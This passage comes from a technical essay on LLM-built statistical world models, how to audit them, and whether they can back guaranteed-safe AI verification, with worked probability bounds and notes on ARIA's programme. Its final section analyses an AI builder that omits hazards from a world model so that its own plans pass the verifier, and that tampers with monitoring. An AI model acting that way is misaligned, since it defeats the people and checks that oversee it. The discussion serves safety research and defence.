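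The score is the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far a whole predictive distribution is from the observed value, so lower is better. For a forecast with no stated uncertainty, it equals the absolute error.

| Method | All tests | Forecasting forwards | Reconstructing the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel Autoresearch | 0.091 | 0.034 | 0.136 |
| AutoGP | 0.120 | 0.028 | 0.194 |
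| CAKE (a language model searches a grammar) | 0.145 | 0.022 | 0.246 |
| Single SE kernel | 0.205 | 0.098 | 0.291 |

The new kernel had the best overall average only because of the reversed tests. AutoGP and CAKE were better at predicting the future. Across all 90 tests, the new kernel beat AutoGP on only 46. In a separate test on the final ten years of each record, CAKE's errors were about half the new kernel's. Using a stronger language model, GPT-6 Astra, didn't help here either. Its kernels scored between 0.191 and 0.198, although it clearly outperformed the original three language models on synthetic functions and enzyme reactions.

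### An accurate program with a false description

The agent registered the winning forecasting kernel as one with an annual cycle. Its formula is

$$k(t,t')=k_{\text{Matérn}}(t,t')+a+\sum_{i=1}^{36}v_i\cos\big(2\pi f_i(t-t')\big)$$

where time runs from 0 to 1 over a record and the Matérn term produces a smooth trend. The frequencies $f_i$ are built around a central value of 0.028. That number looks right, because 0.028 of a 35-year record is one year. But the formula uses it as a frequency, so the wave completes 0.028 of a cycle over the whole record. An annual cycle would need between 25 and 47 cycles per record. Even the fastest of the 36 waves completes only a seventh of a cycle, so together they act as a slow trend. The feature labelled "polynomial" is a constant.

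The agent had confused a period with a frequency before any tuning, and tuning didn't correct the mistake. The mistake didn't show up in the forecasts either, because a slow trend is useful for forecasting these gases. An auditor who trusted the description would wrongly expect the kernel to reproduce a seasonal pattern.

Tuning played a larger part in two other cases. For a kernel designed for synthetic functions, the agent had expected repeating patterns at several scales. After tuning, the kernel only encouraged similar values at points mirrored about the middle of each input. The code for an enzyme-reaction kernel includes standard formulas for the effects of temperature and acidity, but tuning made their weights so small that neither formula made a noticeable difference. Someone checking the code for omissions would wrongly conclude that the model accounts for temperature.

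Suwandi and colleagues found these discrepancies by checking each registered claim against the frozen program. For the enzyme kernel, they picked 100 starting points, changed one input at a time and measured how much the kernel responded. They caution that a flat response at the sampled points doesn't prove that an input never matters. For a kernel that predicts blood glucose, they found that removing the features for meals raised the error from 0.402 to 1.164, but removing the terms that combine meals and insulin lowered it slightly, to 0.380.

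The Automatic Statistician's reports avoid this kind of mismatch because software fills in their templates from the fitted kernel. A report on the greenhouse gas kernel would have printed a period many times longer than the record, which is hard to overlook. But every phrase needs a rule written in advance, so the templates cannot describe a component outside their grammar, such as one that an agent has just invented.

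Readable code helped in one case. The researchers studied the kernel for synthetic functions, replaced its combined form with a sum of two simpler kernels, and cut the test error by 5.7%. But they knew the system well and could test their idea immediately, which is easier than judging a finished program without running it.

### Records of how a model came about

A revision log makes it easier to trace assumptions. AutoStan's agent has to give a reason for every change, so a reader can look up why it adopted heavy-tailed noise. Kernel Autoresearch stores each program's parent and rejects a revision that leaves the code unchanged. But a stated reason can be wrong, as the registered annual cycle was. AutoStan's agent also had to give a reason for adding the kink at zero, even though the true process had none.

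*Multi-Agent Systems for Traceable Bayesian Workflow* (Sun, Gordon and Ge, 2026), presented at LAFI, a workshop on programming languages for statistical inference, describes a system that keeps a fuller record. Specialised agents propose models, write the programs, run inference, interpret the diagnostics and revise. The system outputs a final model and a trace of all the modelling decisions. On datasets from PosteriorDB, a public collection of statistical models and data, its predictions were competitive with existing ones. We cannot tell from the accuracy of the predictions or the completeness of the trace whether a reader could use the trace to find a mistake.

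A trace is also limited to what the agents considered. The demonstration system in *Traceable Multi-Agent System for Knowledge-Based Forecasting* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) draws a diagram of the key factors in a problem and how they affect one another. An auditor could compare the diagram with the variables in the program and ask about any factors the program omits, though this would not reveal a factor missing from both.

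The students who rated CriticAL's output found its code-backed critiques easier to follow than ordinary ones. An auditor can also rerun that code on the final program to check whether a misfit recorded as fixed in the log is really gone. This can't show that the original critic chose the right things to test.

### Larger programs and longer histories

Larger programs take more work to audit. An auditor who also checks how assumptions interact has 45 pairs to check in a program with ten assumptions and 780 in one with forty. Interactions matter because the effect of one line can depend on a number set elsewhere, as with the temperature term.

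Better AI systems may build models that are harder for people to audit. For enzyme reactions, the original trio of language models produced a kernel with nine transformed features. GPT-6 Astra's kernel had 44% less error but 248 features. The features follow a pattern, with ten reaction curves repeated at three scales, so a person doesn't have to study them one by one, but checking that all 248 follow the pattern is better done with software.

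Auditing also takes longer when there are more revisions. At five minutes per attempt, the 15 programs in Dürr's main AutoStan run would take an hour and a quarter to review, and 1,000 attempts would take 83 hours. An auditor can save time by reading only the changes that survived into the final program. But the strength of the evidence for those changes depends on how many others the system tried, so the auditor still needs a reliable count from the log.

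### A second AI reviewer

Another language model could do the reading to save human effort. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small tests of this, each using five Python functions with one planted bug apiece. Some bugs were textbook errors, such as a wrong leap-year rule. Others broke only the conventions of a field. For example, one function called for aircraft maintenance only when both flight hours and flight cycles had passed their limits, although reaching either limit should be enough. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how obscure the convention was and which family of language models did the review. With five bugs per test, a single bug changes the rate by 20 percentage points, so the exact rates mean little. The missing weekly pattern is like the maintenance rule because nothing in the code shows that it should be there.

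A second reviewer adds less when both reviewers tend to miss the same faults. If each reviewer misses 30% of faults, independently of the other, both miss 9%. But suppose 20% of faults are invisible to anyone who has only the code, and each reviewer independently misses an eighth of the rest. Each still misses 30% overall, but together they miss about 21%, and adding more reviewers who have only the code cannot bring that below 20%.

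Using a different family of language models may reduce the overlap, but it doesn't give the reviewer new information. In the repair experiments by Xu and colleagues, statistical diagnostics led to more repairs than a language model's review did, though the advantage varied between models. For the fault program, a mechanic who knows that a worn part often causes trouble for a week would be a more independent reviewer than another language model with the same five lines of code.

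## Whether an automatically built model can support a safety guarantee

A program that passes an audit may be good enough for forecasting. In a safety guarantee, however, a verifier assumes the program describes the world correctly, so any mistake the auditor missed carries over into the conclusion. When the promised risk is lower, a smaller mistake can make the conclusion false.

### What a world model has to cover

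In the guaranteed-safe framework, the world model has to include every potential effect of the AI system and its environment that is relevant to the safety specification. Where feasible, Dalrymple and colleagues want it to overstate these effects rather than understate them. It also needs a description of where it applies and how uncertain its parts are. Some of this uncertainty is Bayesian, meaning it is expressed as probabilities, and some is *Knightian*, meaning nobody has good grounds for choosing a probability.

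The world model also has to predict what would happen if the AI system took a particular action. The revised fault program can't do this because it describes faults under past operation and has no term for the machine's load or maintenance. A verifier therefore couldn't use it to compare two ways of running the machine. Adding a load column to the data might not be enough, because if operators slow the machine down whenever it starts to fail, low load will coincide with many faults in the records.

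Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions stay implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A black-box simulator learned from data |
| 2 | A learned distribution over causal models, tested by whether it gives enough credence to particular models that people made |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
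| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of physical laws |
| 5 | None; the safety specification has to hold in every possible world |

They place probabilistic programs written by language models at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. A program that Box's loop produces without human auditing would reach level 2 at most, and only if it describes causes. One system can mix levels, for example by combining a rigorous model of its sensors with a looser one of the people around it.

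### How model error enters the guarantee

Let $P$ be the real distribution of outcomes and $Q$ the world model's distribution. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event:

$$\text{TV}(P,Q)=\max_A|P(A)-Q(A)|$$

Harm is one such event, so

$$P(\text{harm})\le Q(\text{harm})+\text{TV}(P,Q)$$

The verifier supplies the first term on the right. The second has to come from evidence about the world.

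Suppose the specification allows a chance of at most 1 in 10,000 that the machine has 15 or more faults in a day. Under the steady-rate Poisson program the chance is about 0.00002, so a verifier can correctly prove that the machine meets the specification. Under the negative binomial program the chance is 0.014, or about one day in 73. If that program is right, the proof is still valid, but the real risk is about 140 times the limit. The distance between the two programs is 0.26, so the inequality only guarantees a risk below 26%. The distance would have to be at most 0.00008 to guarantee the specified limit.

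Fifty days of data can't show that a model is this accurate. Any test with a 5% false alarm rate detects a difference between two distributions with probability at most

$$0.05+n\,\text{TV}(P,Q)$$

where $n$ is the number of independent observations. For a distance of 0.00008 and fifty days, this is 5.4%. No choice of test statistic can do better.

Errors can also add up over time. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the world model's distribution for the next step is within $\epsilon$ of the real one. A mathematician can then simulate the two processes jointly so that they agree at each step with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. They stay identical for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$, and while they are identical, harm in one is harm in the other. Therefore

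$$P(\text{harm in }n\text{ steps})\le Q(\text{harm in }n\text{ steps})+1-(1-\epsilon)^n$$

The extra term is at most $n\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.00008$ per day, it reaches about 3% after a year.

The condition "whatever has happened so far" matters if the machine has good and bad weeks. The program with a new rate each day is then right about any single day taken alone, but after three bad days it is wrong about the fourth. An engineer who overlooked the condition and compared only single days would set $\epsilon$ to zero and underestimate the weekly risk.

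The bound also has to hold for the actions the AI system will take, which may differ from those in the data. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a delivery robot that trains mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. It finds a rarely used shortcut that its world model predicts is safe, but the training data include none of the forklifts there. The model's average error over past trips could be tiny while its error on the shortcut is large. A system that chooses plans because they look safe will also tend to choose plans whose safety the model overestimates, much as a loop that keeps the best score tends to keep a lucky one. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety.

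### What a clean record can show

Engineers could instead count how often the harmful event occurs. If its chance is $p$ per day and the days are independent, the probability of 10,000 days without it is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. This probability falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.0003, so 10,000 days without the event bound the daily rate at only about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 days without the event, or 82 years.

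If a fifty-day record contains no day with 15 or more faults, it bounds the chance of such a day at only about 6%. Even if the negative binomial program is right, half of all fifty-day records contain no such day. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a million miles without a test driver's intervention suggests that a vehicle's failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a vehicle with exactly that rate would complete a million miles without a failure 37% of the time. They add that the record may no longer be a reliable basis for prediction if other drivers change how they behave around such vehicles.

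A statistical model can give a much smaller figure than the count supports, but only by assuming how quickly probabilities fall beyond the observed range. The Poisson program's 0.00002 comes mostly from the Poisson formula. To trust that figure, an engineer needs a reason to believe the formula still holds on days far worse than any on record.

### Overstating the risk on purpose

Sometimes physical knowledge can replace the formula. Suppose the machine needs at least two hours to restart after each fault. Then no day can contain more than 13 faults, so 15 is impossible whatever the pattern. A world model that allows every sequence of faults at least two hours apart is a conservative over-approximation. It needs no probabilities, and the guarantee depends only on the two-hour claim, which an engineer can check against the machine's design. But this model also allows 84 faults in a week, so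 it can't certify a weekly limit of 60, even for a machine that would never exceed it.

When nobody knows a useful physical limit, the verifier can test the AI system in several world models and accept it only if it passes in all of them. Of the steady, daily and weekly fault programs, the weekly one gives the worst case for the 60-fault limit, at 7.5%. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour similarly, by listing what people might do without assigning probabilities and checking the specification for each possibility.

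These methods suit narrow domains, where physical laws or an organisation's procedures limit what can happen. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two such projects. One represents business processes as probabilistic models and checks them with verification software. The other develops safety specifications for AI that coordinates electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid, where physical laws determine how much the cables can carry but not when people plug in their cars.

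A guarantee can also include a way to detect that its world model has failed. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) recommends run-time monitoring, in which software checks whether new observations are consistent with the world model. Suppose a verifier used the steady-rate (Poisson) program, but the negative binomial is right. Each day, the monitor divides the negative binomial's probability for that day's count by the Poisson's. It multiplies the daily ratios together and raises an alarm when the product reaches 1,000. If the Poisson program were right, the chance of ever raising a false alarm would be at most 1 in 1,000.

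If the negative binomial is the right model, the logarithm of the product grows by about 0.4 a day, so the alarm sounds after roughly 17 days. In that time there is a 21% chance of at least one day with 15 or more faults. The monitor therefore limits how long people rely on a wrong model, but the first accident may come before the alarm. The alarm is this fast only because someone had already thought of the right alternative.

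### A bound from many theories

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) replace the single world model with a collection of theories. They give each theory a prior probability and update it with Bayes' rule as data arrive. Their guardrail blocks an action if any theory that remains plausible gives it too high a chance of harm.

To decide which theories are plausible, software ranks them by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose the true theory has prior probability $\pi$, and $\alpha$ is below $\delta\pi$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory stays in the plausible set at all times, and

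$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{true theory})\le\max_{i\,\in\,\text{plausible set}}P(\text{harm}\mid\text{theory }i)$$

The proof uses the fact that, under Bayesian updating, the inverse of a theory's posterior probability does not rise on average if that theory generated the data. The probability that its posterior ever falls below $\delta\pi$ is therefore at most $\delta$. The observations don't have to be independent.

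For example, suppose the three fault programs have equal priors and $\delta$ is 5%, so $\alpha$ has to be just below 1/60. Suppose also that the data give the daily program a posterior of 90%, the weekly program 8% and the steady program 2%. All three remain plausible, so the bound on the risk of more than 60 faults in a week is 7.5%. An ordinary weighted average would give 0.8%, which would satisfy a limit of 1%.

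The result depends on the prior probability of the truth. If a language model writes the right kind of program once in 10,000 attempts, and that frequency serves as the prior, $\alpha$ has to be below 5 in a million. The plausible set may then contain many theories that the data have nearly ruled out, and a single one that predicts harm is enough to block an action. If the language model never writes the right program, the program's prior is zero and there is no bound.

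Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated agent that chooses among ten actions up to 25 times. An episode ends in an explosion if a reward exceeds a threshold, so seeking reward conflicts with safety. The theories are 1,024 equally likely rules for the rewards, one of which is always true. A 95% guarantee therefore requires $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. With $\alpha$ close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, which prevented most explosions but left the agent with little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Intermediate values performed much like the weighted average.

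Safety also depends on the limit on risk per action. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was 10%, since 25 actions at that risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one. Bengio and colleagues list the remaining problems, including how to calculate the posteriors efficiently and how to keep a guardrail from being needlessly cautious.

### What researchers are building

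The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds this kind of work through Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme that started in 2024 under Dalrymple. Its original aims were to demonstrate AI systems working under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical domains and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

The programme has since dropped an £18m plan to develop specialised AI for the task and moved the money to tools for formal modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that it did so because he expected general AI systems to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann, now the director, says that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

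According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though the existing ones continue. It now funds eight cybersecurity projects with £22m. A related call is for teams to write software with machine-checked proofs under clearly stated assumptions about attackers. A separate team will try to break each system.

Software is a favourable case because its environment consists largely of other code and of hardware with documented behaviour. Ammann cites an earlier US programme whose verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter. Such successes show that proofs can be useful when engineers understand a system well, but they provide little evidence about world models that an AI system infers from data. For scientific models, such as those in epidemiology, Ammann suggests that the goal of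 verification may have to shift "from correctness to consistency", a weaker goal. Many models from Box's loop would be of this kind.

Delgrange proposes, as future research, something close to Box's loop with a verifier added. A language model writes a world model in a formal modelling language, and the verifier reports any conflicts with the specification. The language model then revises the world model, and the agent uses it to act and collects new data. Only the new data test the world model against reality. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from an international conference, conclude that current methods can't give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems.

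### Objections and replies

A common objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough for a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can include the world model's uncertainty, and that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, which a world model makes explicit. They also argue that if AI systems can plan well enough to be dangerous, accurate world models must be possible. This last reply is weaker, because a system might need to predict only what its plan requires, while a guarantee has to cover every relevant way the plan could cause harm.

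Other critics object to the word "guaranteed". *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* names an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the two most substantial critiques. Dickson accuses most advocates of believing they can prove failure rates of 0% for complex AI systems in the physical world. Martinez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's programme, answers that the specification can include probabilities of harm, so the aim is to quantify the risk. This answers Dickson's charge, but the probabilities still come from a world model that may be wrong.

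A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that over-approximations can be both sound and tight enough to be useful. The commenter supports run-time monitoring but thinks a real guarantee would make it pointless. The point about monitoring is only partly right, because a guarantee depends on its world model being accurate, and monitoring tests whether it is. But the need for a monitor shows that the guarantee is weaker than its name suggests. The objection about over-approximation is harder to answer. Another commenter asks how anyone could produce an over-approximation of human psychology. A list of everything a person might do after talking to a persuasive AI system would include harmful acts, so the verifier would reject nearly every system. Shortening the list would require evidence about what people won't do.

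*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that any fixed, sound verification system has a level of complexity above which it can't certify cases that comply with a policy. A verifier will therefore reject some safe systems, but the certificates it does issue remain valid. Designers can respond by building simpler systems.

The most troublesome objection to Box's loop is that an AI system's own actions can produce data that keep confirming a wrong model. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) analyses agents whose possible world models are all inaccurate. Such an agent settles on the model that best fits the data its actions produce, and unsafe behaviour can become stable as a result. Refitting the model to more data from the same behaviour would not correct it. The remedy is to collect data from actions the agent would not have chosen, which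 may be dangerous.

### When the builder has a stake in the result

An AI system that builds a world model may benefit from leaving something out, even if it has no intention to deceive. Delgrange suggests training the language model that writes world models with a reward for each one the verifier accepts. Such a reward would discourage contradictory world models, but it could also favour those that include fewer hazards, because a route through a warehouse is easier to prove safe if the world model omits the forklifts. The risk is greater if an AI system builds the world model used to check its own plans and acts to get those plans approved.

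Suppose faults rise sharply when the machine's load exceeds 90%, but the recorded loads never exceed 80%. The builder's program is correct up to 80% and treats higher loads as harmless. The program and the truth then give the same probability to every dataset that past operation could have produced, so the total variation distance between them is zero on the data. Held-out scores and predictive checks would not reveal the omission, and more records of the same kind would not help. The distance may still be large on the plan if the plan runs the machine above 90%.

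Standard diagnostics catch many accidental mistakes because such mistakes often leave traces in the data. The detection rates in *Calibration, Not Compilation* come from planted faults that were not designed to evade the checks. Those rates don't apply to a builder that knows the checks, because it can confine its omissions to conditions the checks never cover.

Bengio and colleagues describe a related case in which the data can favour the wrong theory. Under one theory, harm counts when it occurs, and under the other, it counts when a monitoring system records it. As long as the monitoring system works, the two theories make identical predictions. If it fails, the data favour the second theory, because they come from that system. Their cautious bound offers some protection, since both theories stay in the plausible set until the first failure. If tampering with the monitoring system also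 counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt. But the first theory has to be in the set, and a builder with a stake in the result could leave it out.

Checking the proof doesn't solve this problem, because a proof checker can't compare the world model with the machine. It does make it safer to accept proofs from an untrusted AI system. Dalrymple points out in the ARIA interview that a trusted proof checker is much harder for AI systems to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. Ammann accepts that trust then concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit, and she treats the reliability of the AI agents as an open question. If the world model is readable code, auditors may notice that load has no effect above 80%. If it includes a neural network, there may be little to read. Dalrymple and colleagues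 note that a backdoor planted in an AI model can be cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

A second world model can help if its builder has no stake in the outcome. This builder should not see the first model or the plan awaiting approval, since a builder who doesn't know the plan would find it hard to tailor an omission to it. An evaluator can then compare the two models' predictions for the proposed actions, including at loads outside the records. If the predictions differ at a load of 95%, engineers can raise the load in small steps under controlled conditions to collect the data missing from the records.

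The evaluator also has to combine the two models carefully. If it averages their predictions, a builder with a stake in the outcome can dilute a warning by submitting many programs that predict no harm. If it uses the highest risk that any plausible model predicts, one honest builder can stop a dangerous plan, though a careless one can also block a safe plan. The evaluator should set the prior probabilities itself, or the builders could use them to exclude a rival's model from the plausible set.

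All of this depends on how independent the builders are. A second copy of the same language model may overlook the same hazards as the first, just as a second AI reviewer may, and separate runs produced little variety in Wahl and colleagues' neuron experiment. A builder with different information would add more. This could be an engineer working from the machine's design documents or a team that has tested the machine at high load. Even a published model that predates the AI system could serve as a basic check if it covers the hazard in question.
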